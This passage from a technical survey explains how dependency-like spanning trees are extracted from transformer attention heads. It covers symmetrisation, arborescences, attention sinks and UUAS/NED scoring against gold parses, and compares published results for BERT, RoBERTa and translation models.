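| **bird** | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Under the maximum, and with [SEP] attending only to itself, the full tree has the edges the–[SEP], bird–[SEP] and red–bird. The words-only tree keeps red–bird and adds the–red. If we rescale the rows, the weights from "the" grow tenfold, to 0.50 for "red" and 0.40 for "bird", while the weight from "red" to "bird" rises only to 0.375. The tree becomes the–red and the–bird, so both edges now come from the weights of "the", the word that had attended least to other words before rescaling.

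Neither Htut and colleagues nor Ravishankar and colleagues describe such rescaling. AlMarri did rescale the rows, but removed only padding (the filler tokens that bring sentences to a common length) beforehand. BERT's masking already leaves padding with almost no attention, so this rescaling should hardly change the weights.

### Combining the two directions

One matrix can produce different trees depending on the symmetrisation. In the example below, each row's word attends to the words in the columns, and the rest of its attention goes to itself or to words outside the table.

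| | saw | red | bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| **saw** | – | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **red** | 0.15 | – | 0.80 |
| **bird** | 0.45 | 0.02 | – |

The link between "red" and "bird" is almost entirely one-way, while "saw" and "bird" attend to each other equally. Four common rules give the following weights and trees:

| Rule | red–bird | saw–bird | saw–red | Edges of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | red–bird, saw–red |
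| Mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.325 | saw–bird, red–bird |
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.15 | saw–bird, saw–red |
| Product | 0.016 | 0.203 | 0.075 | saw–bird, saw–red |

The maximum keeps one-way attention at full strength, the mean halves it, and the minimum uses only the weaker direction. The product penalises asymmetry less than the minimum does when one direction is very strong. Weights of 0.90 and 0.20, for instance, rank above a mutual 0.30 under the product (0.18 against 0.09) but below it under the minimum. Here the mean happens to recover both dependency edges, saw–bird and red–bird, but with other weights a different rule would do better.

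One-way attention is common in attention heads that track grammar. Clark and colleagues listed the best attention head for each of 14 grammatical relations, and in all but one the dependent attends to its head word. They think this is because a dependent has only one head word, while a head word can have several dependents to split its attention between. One-way attention favours using the maximum, which doesn't require the head word to attend back. Ravishankar and colleagues used the product because attention heads differ in which direction they track, and they likened it to the joint probability of the two words attending to each other. The product treats both directions alike, but it ranks a link low when only one of them is strong.

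The choice of symmetrisation also affects whether the tree is a star centred on [SEP]. Under the minimum or the product, the weight of each link to [SEP] depends partly on the attention from [SEP] back to the word, so no share of attention to [SEP] short of 100% guarantees a star. If the attention back is close to zero, even weak mutual attention between words can produce stronger links. A head whose tree is a star under the maximum, which Cherniavskii and colleagues used, could therefore have a tree full of word–word edges under the product.

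Perez and Reinauer compared all four rules as inputs to a classifier. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or not, they used BERT trained on the task for four epochs, and accuracy ranged only from 80.8% for the product to 81.5% for the minimum. The product did much worse on film reviews. With a network design tuned for CoLA, its accuracy was 54% to 64%, compared with 88% to 91% for the maximum and the mean. Tuning the design on the reviews raised the product's accuracy to between 76% and 86%. The product probably does worse on reviews because they are longer, averaging 88 tokens compared with 11 for CoLA sentences. Attention weights tend to be smaller in longer texts, and multiplying two small weights puts nearly every distance close to 1. Perez and Reinauer concluded that the choice of rule isn't crucial for overall performance. However, their classifier's input doesn't include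 which words the edges connect, so similar accuracy isn't evidence that the rules produce similar trees.

There are other ways to get one number per pair. Mareček and Rosa (2018), in *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, scored two tokens by how often other tokens attend to both of them:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_m w_{mi}\, w_{mj}$$

Under this rule, two words can be strongly linked without attending to each other. If "bird" puts 0.20 of its attention on "the" and 0.40 on "red", that adds 0.08 to the score of the–red, which isn't a dependency edge. Mareček and Rosa averaged the 16 heads in each layer of a translation model and combined the layers, so their trees describe the whole network rather than a single head. They looked for a directed version of the score but found no sensible one, because many of the links had no clear direction.

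### Undirected trees and arborescences

Dependency trees are directed, so several studies extract a directed tree instead of symmetrising. An arborescence is a directed tree in which one word is the root and every other word has exactly one parent. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the maximum arborescence, which is the one with the largest total weight.

1. Every word except the root picks its best parent.
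2. If the picks contain no loop, they form the maximum arborescence.
3. If there is a loop, as when two words pick each other, the algorithm treats it as a single vertex and looks for a parent for it outside the loop. Taking that parent means dropping one link of the loop, so the algorithm compares what each option gains with what it gives up.
4. It repeats these steps until no loops remain.

In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) applied this algorithm to each head of several translation models. Since attention weights don't indicate which word is the root, they used the root of the gold parse. Htut and colleagues did the same for BERT.

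For the three-word matrix above, let the parent of a word be a word that it attends to, and let "saw" be the root. "Red" attends to "bird" with weight 0.80 and "bird" attends to "saw" with weight 0.45, so the arborescence has the edges red–bird and saw–bird. The undirected tree, built after symmetrising with the maximum, has red–bird and saw–red. The weight of saw–red, 0.50, comes from the attention from "saw" to "red". The arborescence can't use that attention because it would make "red" the parent of "saw", and the root has no parent.

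If any word can be the root, the best arborescence in this example is rooted at "bird" instead of the gold root, "saw". "Red" again attaches to "bird" at 0.80 and "saw" attaches to "red" at 0.50, for a total of 1.30, compared with 1.25 when "saw" is the root. The tree rooted at "bird" has only one of the two dependency edges, so the gold root supplies information that the attention weights lack. Htut and colleagues acknowledge that using the gold root may slightly inflate their results, though equally for all the models they compare.

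Raganato and Tiedemann score a tree by the percentage of words with the right parent, and they count the root as correct. On sentences of about 21 words, the root adds nearly 5 percentage points. Their trees from random weights with the gold root scored 10.1%, so almost half of that score comes from the root.

The result also depends on which word in an attention link counts as the parent. Htut and colleagues describe a graph with edges from the attending word to the attended word, so the attending word is the parent. With "saw" as the root, the three-word matrix then gives a tree with edges saw–red (0.50) and red–bird (0.80), which contains one dependency edge instead of two.

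This convention fits attention heads in which head words attend to their dependents. It suits the opposite pattern badly, though Clark and colleagues found that pattern more often. Suppose that in "She saw the red bird" every dependent attends strongly to its head word: "she" and "bird" to "saw", and "the" and "red" to "bird". "Saw" is the root and can't have a parent, and "bird" can have only one, so the algorithm can use at most one of these four links. Weaker weights decide the rest of the tree. An undirected tree built from weights symmetrised with the maximum would contain all four. Real attention heads are less tidy, but the procedure may understate how closely some of them match syntax.

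Combining the directions first removes the problem. In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) chose up to four heads for each grammatical relation in each direction. They transposed the dependent-to-parent matrix to align it with the parent-to-dependent one, then took a weighted geometric average of the two, giving more weight to the more accurate direction. They then kept the largest value for each pair of words across all relations and fixed the gold root by setting its row to zero. The resulting tree can draw on dozens of heads, so it is not evidence about any single head.

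Ravishankar and colleagues ran Chu-Liu/Edmonds on the entrywise product of the attention matrix and its transpose. This product is symmetric, so the directed algorithm finds an undirected maximum spanning tree. Pointing the edges of an undirected tree away from any root gives an arborescence with the same total weight, because both directions of each edge have equal weight, so the choice of root has no effect. H0 would produce exactly these trees from the words alone with product symmetrisation, which makes this the parsing study closest to the topological ones.

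### Merging the pieces of a word

BERT split about 8% of the words into pieces in the Wall Street Journal text that Clark and colleagues used. To get attention between words, they added up the attention to a word's pieces and averaged the attention from them, as did Ravishankar and colleagues. Adding makes sense because attention to any piece is attention to the word. Averaging keeps each word's outgoing attention at a total of 1.

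Htut and colleagues instead describe adding both rows and columns. The row of a two-piece word then sums to 2 before special tokens are removed, and its outgoing links are twice as strong as they would be with averaging. If both pieces of "snowing" put 0.30 on "today", the sum is 0.60 and the average is 0.30. A link of 0.45 from an unsplit word would rank below the sum but above the average. When attending words are the parents, adding the rows also makes split words more likely to be chosen as parents, for a reason unrelated to grammar.

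The treebank can also divide a word where the model's tokens don't. Htut and colleagues merged tokens until the two divisions agreed, and in the evaluation they attached all the later parts of a merged word to its first part, so those edges come from a fixed rule rather than the head's attention. Raganato and Tiedemann avoided the issue by training their translation models on whole words, with a vocabulary of 100,000 per language. Topological studies leave the pieces of a word as separate vertices, so each extra piece adds a bar to the barcode.

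The main studies made these choices:

| Study | Vertices | The two directions | What it extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kushnareva and colleagues | All tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP] | Maximum | H0 of the undirected graph |
| Cherniavskii and colleagues | All tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP] | Maximum | H0 of the undirected graph |
| Perez and Reinauer | All tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP] | Maximum, mean, minimum and product compared | H0 of the undirected graph, and a directed version |
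| AlMarri | All tokens except padding, with rows rescaled | Mean | H0 of the undirected graph |
| Raganato and Tiedemann | Whole words | Kept separate | Arborescence from the gold root |
| Clark and colleagues | Words, with columns summed and rows averaged | Each tested separately | Each word's strongest link, with no tree |
| Htut and colleagues | Words, with columns and rows summed | Kept separate | Arborescence from the gold root, and each word's strongest link |
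| Limisiewicz and colleagues | Words | Weighted geometric average over chosen heads | Arborescence from the gold root |
| Ravishankar and colleagues | Words, with columns summed and rows averaged | Product | Arborescence, equivalent to an undirected tree |

### Models that attend only to earlier tokens

In GPT-type models, only one of the two attention weights between a pair of tokens is nonzero, so the mean is always half the maximum and both rules give the same tree. The minimum and the product are zero for every pair, so they can't be used.

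The directed tree is much simpler to find if each token's parent must be an earlier token that it attends to. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) prove in *StructLens* that each token's highest-weight parent can then be chosen independently of the others. The links always lead backwards, so they can't form a loop, and following them from any token ends at the first one. Any set of choices is therefore a valid tree, and the highest-weight choices give the highest total weight. Sakajo and colleagues built their trees from similarities between the tokens' vectors instead of attention, but the proof works for any weights.

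Even here, the directed and undirected trees can differ. Suppose the second token puts 0.10 of its attention on the first, and the third token puts 0.50 on the first and 0.45 on the second. The arborescence links both later tokens to the first, with weights 0.10 and 0.50. The undirected tree links the third token to each of the other two, with weights 0.50 and 0.45. Building an undirected tree also involves comparing weights from different rows. This favours links from early tokens, because the second token divides its attention between two tokens and the twentieth among twenty.

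The gold root usually can't be the starting point in these models. If words attend to their parents, the first word must be the root because it has no earlier word to attend to. If parents attend to their dependents, the last word must be the root. In "She saw the red bird", the gold root is the second word, which neither convention allows, so the procedure that Htut and colleagues used for BERT doesn't work here.

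The first token can also cause a problem equivalent to the [SEP] problem. In many heads it is an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of the attention whatever token it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the share at 20% to 50% in some cases, even when the first token only marks the beginning of the text. In the directed tree, a token attaches to the sink whenever it gives the sink more attention than it gives any other earlier token, so a share of 20% can be enough. The tree is a star centred on the sink if every later token attaches this way.

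According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink while trying to make models run efficiently on long texts. When they kept only the most recent tokens in memory, the model's predictions became drastically worse as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Permanently keeping the first four fixed this.

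The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even if no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) tested how much position matters by inserting a fixed token at a chosen place in the training texts. Near the beginning, for example in second place, the fixed token drew attention away from the first token. When the fixed token was more than about 16 tokens in, the first token became the sink again. The paper also found that the sink's value vector varies much less than those of other tokens, and concluded that the sink doesn't depend on meaning.

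*One Token Is Enough* (2026) interprets sinks as protection against mixing the information from different tokens too much. If a sink's vector is small, attention to it adds little to the head's output, so each token keeps more of its own information. This resembles the no-op that Clark and colleagues proposed for [SEP]. It also fits an observation in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that a gate allowing a head to output nothing removes the need for a sink.

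The same paper describes a rival view that sinks aren't empty, in which the model stores information at the first token and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that affects the output. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) looks for the mechanism behind sinks in the circuits of one model, and *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) looks for it in the geometry of the tokens' vectors. Whether or not sinks carry information, a link to one isn't a grammatical relation between two words, so a comparison with a parse should leave it out.

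Removing the sink is easy when the first token is a marker. If the text starts with a word, that word may become the sink, and deleting it would delete part of the sentence. Adding a marker at the start can avoid this if the model was trained with one. This may still fail in diffusion language models, which generate text by revising it over several passes. *One Token Is Enough* reports that their sinks move between passes and often fall on mask tokens or white space, so a researcher would have to locate the sink in each attention matrix before removing it.

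## Scoring an attention tree against a gold parse

The usual measure of how well an attention tree matches a parse is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, define it as the percentage of undirected edges placed correctly. For an extracted tree *T* and a gold tree *G* on the same *n* words,

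$$\text{UUAS} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{n-1}$$

This is the formula for H0 skeleton overlap, with a parse in place of the second network's tree. It doesn't depend on which word of a pair is the head or on the relation between them. Because both trees have *n* − 1 edges, recall (the proportion of gold edges that the attention tree recovers) equals precision (the proportion of the attention tree's edges that are correct).

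The five-word attention tree from earlier (she–saw, the–bird, red–bird and saw–the) has three of the four dependency edges, so its UUAS is 3/4 = 0.75.

A study can score a whole treebank by pooling all the edges or by averaging the sentences' scores. If one sentence has 3 of its 4 edges correct and another has 8 of 20, the pooled score is 11/24, or 0.46, while the average is 0.575. Pooling gives more weight to long sentences, which usually score lower.

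### Is the wrong edge a syntactic error?

The attention tree differs from the parse in only one edge, with saw–the in place of saw–bird. It still keeps "the", "red" and "bird" together and attaches them to the verb as a group, but through the wrong word. For each of the ten pairs of words, the number of edges separating them in the two trees differs by at most one.

*Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation* (Schwartz, Abend and colleagues, 2011) calls this kind of difference an edge-flip. Two words swap the roles of head and dependent, and the new head takes over the link to the rest of the sentence. An undirected score still counts the edge the–bird as correct, but it counts the link to "saw" as an error because that link has moved.

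Their alternative measure, Neutral Edge Direction (NED), accepts a word's attachment if its parent in the extracted tree is its gold parent, gold child or gold grandparent. This requires a rooted tree, so we root the extracted tree at "saw". "The" then attaches to "saw", its gold grandparent, and "bird" attaches to "the", its gold child. "She" and "red" attach to their gold parents. NED accepts all four attachments, so the tree scores 1.00, excluding the root.

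By this measure the wrong edge is a near miss. However, "saw" and "the" are also neighbours, so a head that favoured nearby words could produce the same edge. NED is also more lenient than UUAS towards trees unrelated to grammar. The chain that links each word to the next scores 0.50 on UUAS here but 0.75 on NED. Schwartz and colleagues recommend reporting NED with a standard attachment score, because linguists agree which word is the head in some pairs, such as "big house".

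### Random trees and chains

A random tree on *n* words uses *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and every pair is equally likely, so it contains each gold edge with probability 2/*n*. Its expected UUAS is therefore also 2/*n*, which is 0.40 for five words and 0.10 for twenty. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) reports that maximum spanning trees built from random matrices scored 0.09 on Wall Street Journal text and 0.10 on English PUD. On Wall Street Journal sentences of at most ten words they scored 0.29, so short sentences inflate UUAS.

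Some studies extract only projective trees, in which no edges cross when drawn above the sentence. Hoover and colleagues found that this constraint alone raises the random score on the Wall Street Journal text from 0.09 to 0.22. The constraint favours edges between neighbouring words, which can't cross any other edge, and many gold edges join neighbours. Of the 125 possible trees on five words, 55 have no crossing edges. Each pair of neighbours is linked in 30 of those 55, compared with 50 of all 125. Minimum spanning trees from H0 can have crossing edges, so the lower random score is the right baseline for them.

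The chain of neighbouring words is a much harder baseline to beat. It links each word to the next, so its UUAS is the proportion of gold edges that join neighbours. In the example, two of the four gold edges do, she–saw and red–bird. Hewitt and Manning report 48.9% for the chain on Wall Street Journal text, and Hoover and colleagues report 49% on a different section of it and 42% on English PUD. Hoover and colleagues also drew random trees with the same edge lengths as the gold tree. These scored 37%, so edge lengths alone are enough to score well above chance.

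Studies often use a right-branching tree as the baseline. It links each word to the next with all the edges pointing the same way, so it is the same as the chain if direction is ignored. If direction is scored, the result depends heavily on which way the edges point. On English PUD, Limisiewicz and colleagues report 35.5% for a right-branching baseline and 11.0% for a left-branching one, both with the gold root.

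An attention head can match the chain's score by following word order alone. Suppose every word except the last puts more than half of its attention on the next word, and the last word puts less than half on any word that isn't its neighbour. If the symmetrised weight is the larger of the two attention weights between a pair of words, every link between neighbours weighs more than 1/2 and every other link weighs less. Kruskal's algorithm takes the links between neighbours first, and these connect the whole sentence, so the tree is the chain and the head scores about 0.49 on Wall Street Journal text. The same argument applies to a head that attends to the previous word.

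### Accuracy by edge length

Scoring edges between neighbouring words separately from longer edges shows whether a tree reflects more than word order. The example attention tree recovers both gold edges between neighbours and one of the two longer gold edges, so its recall is 1.00 for neighbours and 0.50 for longer edges. The chain's recall is 1.00 for neighbours and 0 for longer edges. Precision can differ from recall within each group. Only two of the attention tree's three edges between neighbours are correct, so its precision for that group is 0.67.

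Hoover and colleagues applied this check to trees built from a different quantity, which measures how much one word helps a language model predict another. The trees from BERT-large had a UUAS of 0.47, and those from XLNet-base, a model that learns to predict words in varying orders, had 0.45. BERT-large recovered 81% of the gold edges between neighbours but only 13% of the longer edges, which word order can't explain. Random projective trees recovered almost as many of the longer edges (10%). Despite its lower UUAS, XLNet-base recovered 25% of the longer edges, almost twice as many as BERT-large, and 66% of those between neighbours.

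### Accuracy by relation

A head can also track one grammatical relation very well and still have a low UUAS. Determiners account for about a tenth of the gold edges in the Wall Street Journal text that Hoover and colleagues used. A head that linked every determiner to its noun and got the other edges right only by chance would score less than 0.20.

Many studies therefore score each relation separately, and need a baseline for each. The positional baseline finds the most common offset between a dependent and its head word for that relation, such as one word to the left, and always predicts that offset. Htut and colleagues give these accuracies on English PUD:

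| Relation | Positional baseline |
|---|---|
| Adjectival modifier | 78.7% |
| Determiner | 56.7% |
| Object | 40.5% |
| Subject | 40.4% |
| Preposition (attached to its noun) | 38.7% |

A head that is right 80% of the time is therefore unremarkable for adjectives but far above the baseline for objects. Comparing languages makes the test stricter. Ravishankar and colleagues report that the baseline for subjects is 39% in English but only 10% in Hindi, where the object often stands between the subject and the verb. One head in multilingual BERT found 60% of subject edges in English and 52% in Hindi. No single offset could do this.

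Researchers still use this baseline to decide which heads count as syntactic. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 whose strongest link from a verb goes to its subject at least 10% more often than the baseline predicts. They forced these heads to attend to the wrong noun, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is", and checked whether the model's next word still suited "flower". On a scale from 0 (the model treats "bed" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "flower" as the subject), the average over 46 such sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72. Only one of two measures showed a significantly larger effect than the same change to random heads. A high score against the parse shows that a head's attention matches it, but the model may get the same information elsewhere.

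### Untrained models

Comparing a trained network with a randomly weighted one of the same architecture shows how much of a score comes from training. In Htut and colleagues' untrained BERT, the best head for each relation was right only 11% to 22% of the time, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't make attention heads line up with syntax.

A baseline matters more when the scoring method itself learns from parses. Hewitt and Manning trained a linear transformation of a network's word vectors to make distances between the vectors match distances in the gold tree. With an untrained layer on top of word vectors that ignore context, this method scored 59.8%, almost 11 points above the chain. With BERT-base it scored 79.8%. A spanning tree taken directly from attention weights has no parameters trained on parses, so it lacks this advantage and its scores aren't comparable with these.

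### The best of many heads

BERT-base produces 144 trees for each sentence and BERT-large produces 384. Studies usually report the best head's score. This score tends to be too high if the head is selected and scored on the same sentences, because the highest score is likely to be partly due to chance.

This bias shrinks as the amount of data grows. Suppose all 144 heads had a true UUAS of 0.40. On 1,000 sentences of 21 words there are 20,000 edges, and if these are independent, each head's measured score has a standard error of about 0.0035. The best of the 144 would score about 2.6 standard errors too high, at 0.41. With only 50 sentences, it would score 0.44. Edges in the same sentence aren't independent, which makes the bias larger, but the bias is smaller when one head is clearly better than the others. For whole trees on a treebank the size of English PUD, the bias is probably 0.01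 or 0.02.

It can be much larger for rare relations. The highest score in Htut and colleagues' untrained BERT is 22.2%, for clausal subjects (as in "*What she said* surprised us"). Their percentages for this relation are all multiples of 1/27, which implies that there were 27 examples and the best head got six right. If each head had a 10% chance of being right on each example, about 18 of the 384 heads would get six or more. For determiners and objects, which are far more common, the best untrained head got only about 13%.

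The untrained model is a fair comparison in this respect, because its score also comes from the best of 384 heads. The chain's score involves no such selection, so a best head that beats it by a point may not really be better.

The remedy is to choose the head on one set of sentences and score it on another. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose their heads on 1,000 automatically parsed sentences from the European Parliament and scored the trees on English PUD. Ten sentences were enough to choose heads that beat the positional baseline for non-clausal relations. For comparison, they also repeated Raganato and Tiedemann's single-head method, but reported the head that did best on the test sentences, which favoured the older method.

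Consistent results across languages are also evidence that a head's high score isn't luck. In Ravishankar and colleagues' study, the same head, the eighth in layer 10, had the highest UUAS in seven of 18 languages. The treebanks are translations of the same sentences, so these aren't independent samples, but one head out of 144 would rarely come first so often by chance alone.

Other studies reduce the choice of head and layer or show how it affects the score. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) averages all the heads in a layer before building a tree, so only the layer has to be chosen. *More Room for Language* (2024) reports the best head's UUAS as its main result but also gives every other head's score. In the acceptability experiment, AlMarri avoided selecting a head by giving the classifier the features of every head, though this can't show which head,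 if any, follows syntax.

Choosing a separate head for each relation involves even more selection. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) finds the head with the highest recall for each relation and computes an overall attachment score from these heads. This score describes a group of heads, and it depends on knowing each word's relation unless a rule selects among the heads' predictions.

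### Annotation schemes

The gold tree can change with the annotation scheme while the attention stays the same. In a scheme that makes the article the head of its phrase, the gold edges are she–saw, saw–the, the–bird and red–bird, which are the same edges as in the attention tree.

| Tree | UUAS, UD | UUAS, article as head | NED, UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention tree | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chain | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
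| UD tree itself | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The attention tree gains 0.25 under the new scheme, but so does the chain, because the article is next to the verb. The attention tree's lead over the chain is the same in every column, so the lead is more informative than the score.

Prepositions have a similar effect. For "She sat in the tree", the chain gets two of the four UD edges but three of the four in Stanford Dependencies, which has sat–in instead of sat–tree. This may partly explain why Hoover and colleagues' chain scores 0.49 on the Wall Street Journal text, which has Stanford annotation, but 0.42 on English PUD, though the texts differ too.

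To measure how much two schemes can disagree on the same text, Schwartz and colleagues converted one section of the Wall Street Journal treebank to dependencies using two common sets of rules and scored one result against the other. Only 85.6% of words had the same head. Ignoring direction raised the agreement to 90.3%, and NED raised it to 95.3%. Even a tree that perfectly matched one scheme would therefore have an undirected score of only about 90% under the other. Structures on which linguists disagree, such as prepositional phrases, verbs with auxiliaries and sequences of names, involved 42.9% of the words in the treebank's standard training sections.

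Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the gold UD annotation to suit BERT. Among other things, they made the verb "to be" the root in sentences like "a cat is an animal", and attached each item in a list to the one before it instead of the first. With up to four heads combined, accuracy on subjects was 76.0% with the changes and 70.1% without them. They chose the changes after looking at BERT's attention, so the higher figure shows how that attention differs from UD but isn't an independent test of BERT's syntax. They used unmodified UD to score whole trees.

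Annotation also affects comparisons between languages. Ravishankar and colleagues report that the chain scores 36% in English, 52% in Turkish and 55% in Korean. They suggest the scores differ because UD favours links between content words, which are more often neighbours in languages that use word endings where English uses separate function words. A UUAS of 50% would be well above the chain in English but below it in Korean.

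### Punctuation

Hewitt and Manning ignore punctuation when they compute UUAS and describe this as standard, while Htut and colleagues score it as one of the relations. In "She saw the red bird.", UD attaches the full stop to "saw", which adds a fifth gold edge. The chain links the full stop to "bird", so its score falls from 0.50 to 0.40. If the attention tree's other edges stay the same, its score rises from 0.75 to 0.80 if the full stop joins "saw" and falls to 0.60 if it joins any other word.

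This probably explains why two studies give different scores for the chain on English PUD. Hoover and colleagues report 0.42 for sentences that average 17.7 words, or about 7 correct edges out of 16.7. With punctuation marks counted as words, the average sentence has about 21 words and 20 edges. If almost none of the extra edges join neighbours, the chain still gets about 7 right, for a score of 0.35. Ravishankar and colleagues, who don't mention removing punctuation, report 0.36.

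Leaving punctuation out is reasonable because its attachment is largely a convention, but the stage at which it is removed can affect the score. Removing it before building the tree forces the algorithm to connect the words directly. If it is removed only at scoring, two groups of words may have been connected only through a comma, which leaves fewer than *n* − 1 edges between words. Recall and precision then differ, and dividing by *n* − 1 gives only recall.

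## How closely spanning trees from attention heads match gold parses

On English text, the best single attention heads recover between about 37% and 47% of the gold edges, depending on the model and the method, while a tree that links each word to the next recovers about 36%. Some heads do far better on a particular grammatical relation, and trees built from several heads score higher than trees built from one. Nearly all of these scores date from 2018 to 2023 and come from BERT, its close relatives or small translation models, so they may not hold for current language models.

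### Translation models

Two papers from a 2018 workshop built trees from transformers that translate English. In one, Mareček and Rosa ran Kruskal's algorithm on a graph in which two words have a strong link if other words tend to attend to both, so their trees are the H0 trees of that graph. They compared the trees for 42 Wall Street Journal sentences with standard analyses by eye, without computing a score. Many trees had small groups of function words attached to a content word, as in UD. The groups were often connected through commas, conjunctions or prepositions, as in the Prague Dependency Treebank, which follows different conventions. Because the trees could match any of several schemes, some resemblance was likely whatever the attention reflected, and the paper had no baseline for comparison.

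Raganato and Tiedemann trained seven models to translate English into Czech, German, Estonian, Finnish, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. In each model, they extracted a directed tree from each of the 48 heads that process the English sentence. The best of these 336 heads was in the Chinese model, and its trees attached 38.9% of words in English PUD to the right parent. The right-branching tree scored 35.1%, and a supervised parser of the time scored 88.2%.

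In five of the other six models, the best head scored between 35.1% and 36.1%. In the sixth, the Turkish model, it reached only 31.8%. That model had learned from about 206,000 sentence pairs, while the others had between 1 million and 51 million. The five higher scores are close to the baseline, which suggests that those heads mostly linked each word to the next. Raganato and Tiedemann saw this pattern in the high-scoring trees they drew. Some lower-scoring heads made longer links, such as one between "dress" and "stuffy", so the highest-scoring head didn't necessarily reflect the most syntax.

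### Single relations in BERT and RoBERTa

Htut and colleagues carried out the most detailed early study of language models. They ran English PUD through the cased and uncased versions of BERT-large (the uncased one ignores capital letters) and through RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer on more text. They extracted links from all 384 heads of each model in two ways.

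The best-link method links each word to the word it attends to most. These links needn't form a tree, because the method looks for specialist heads that track one relation. It ignores direction, so a gold edge is matched if either word attends most to the other. The spanning-tree method extracts a maximum arborescence from the gold root to look for a generalist head whose attention resembles a whole parse.

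These are the best-link accuracies for some of the relations, in percent, each from whichever head did best on that relation:

| Relation | BERT-large, uncased | BERT-large, cased | RoBERTa | Positional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 60.7 | 56.8 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| Object | 86.4 | 77.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 93.2 | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| Preposition | 88.8 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 38.7 |
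| Noun modifying a noun | 66.7 | 51.7 | 47.4 | 35.4 |
| Adverbial modifier | 62.6 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| Adjectival modifier | 84.0 | 82.7 | 79.3 | 78.7 |

In uncased BERT, the scores for objects and prepositions exceed the baseline by the widest margins. The adjective score is nearly as high but only about 5 points above the baseline. The two versions of BERT have the same architecture, but their scores differ by 9 points on objects and 15 on noun modifiers, so a head that specializes in one relation in one trained model may have no equally good counterpart in another.

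Htut and colleagues also tested whether further training changes these patterns. They fine-tuned uncased BERT-large separately on CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are acceptable, and MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The syntactic heads' accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points for every relation in their results except clausal subjects, where it rose by 3.8 points, or one more correct example out of 27.

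MNLI had a larger effect on clauses. Accuracy on adverbial clauses (as in "She left *when it rained*") rose from 26.6% to 34.5%, and on clausal subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. Htut and colleagues suggest that a task about meaning encourages longer-distance links. The clausal-subject result is weak support because it reflects only four more correct examples. Accuracy on most of the shorter relations fell slightly.

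### Whole trees from one head

The spanning trees gave much weaker results. Htut and colleagues found that the best trees from the trained models scored well above those from an untrained BERT, but mostly only slightly above the right-branching tree. The comparison slightly favoured attention, because only the attention trees started from the gold root. Within these trees, the best heads beat the positional baseline by a large margin on subjects and objects, but not on adjectival or adverbial modifiers. For the four relations they compared, RoBERTa had the lowest accuracy of the trained models with the best-link method and the highest with the spanning-tree method, so the ranking of models depended on how they extracted the links.

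They concluded that BERT has specialist heads but "no generalist head that performs holistic parsing significantly better than a trivial baseline". Kushnareva and colleagues describe the same study more favourably, as achieving a "prominent" UUAS, which they take as a sign that attention graphs can capture dependency relations. The study supports that claim for single relations, and *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) cites it for that. The difference between capturing single relations and whole parses matters for topology because H0 features sum or average over every edge of a head's tree, including edges outside its speciality.

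Ravishankar and colleagues got better whole trees from single heads. They extracted H0 trees on the words, with product symmetrisation, from multilingual BERT, which learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. The best head beat the chain in all 18 languages they tested, by 6.4 points on average, but the lead varied a great deal:

| Language | Chain | Best head | Layer and head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 10-8 |
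| German | 36 | 49 | 10-8 |
| English | 36 | 47 | 10-8 |
| Russian | 42 | 51 | 10-8 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 9-2 |
| Arabic | 50 | 53 | 7-6 |
| Hindi | 46 | 48 | 2-3 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 2-3 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | 2-3 |

In the seven languages where the eighth head of layer 10 did best, it beat the chain by between 6 and 13 points. The third head of layer 2 did best in French, Italian, Chinese and Japanese, but never beat the chain by more than two points. A head that mostly links neighbouring words would produce that pattern. Picking the best of 144 heads on the test sentences could also add about one or two points by chance, so the French, Italian and Chinese results provide almost no evidence that any single head reflects syntax.

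Ravishankar and colleagues found no typological explanation for the low scores on French and Italian. They suspect that tokenization lowers the scores on Chinese and Japanese. Multilingual BERT splits Chinese text, and the Chinese characters in Japanese text, into single characters, so some heads may be combining characters into words.

The 11-point lead in English seems to contradict Htut and colleagues' findings, but the two studies used different models. Htut and colleagues also built directed trees, which can miss most of the links in an attention head where dependents attend to their head words. Neither study ran the other's procedure on its own model, so it's unclear how much of the gap these differences explain.

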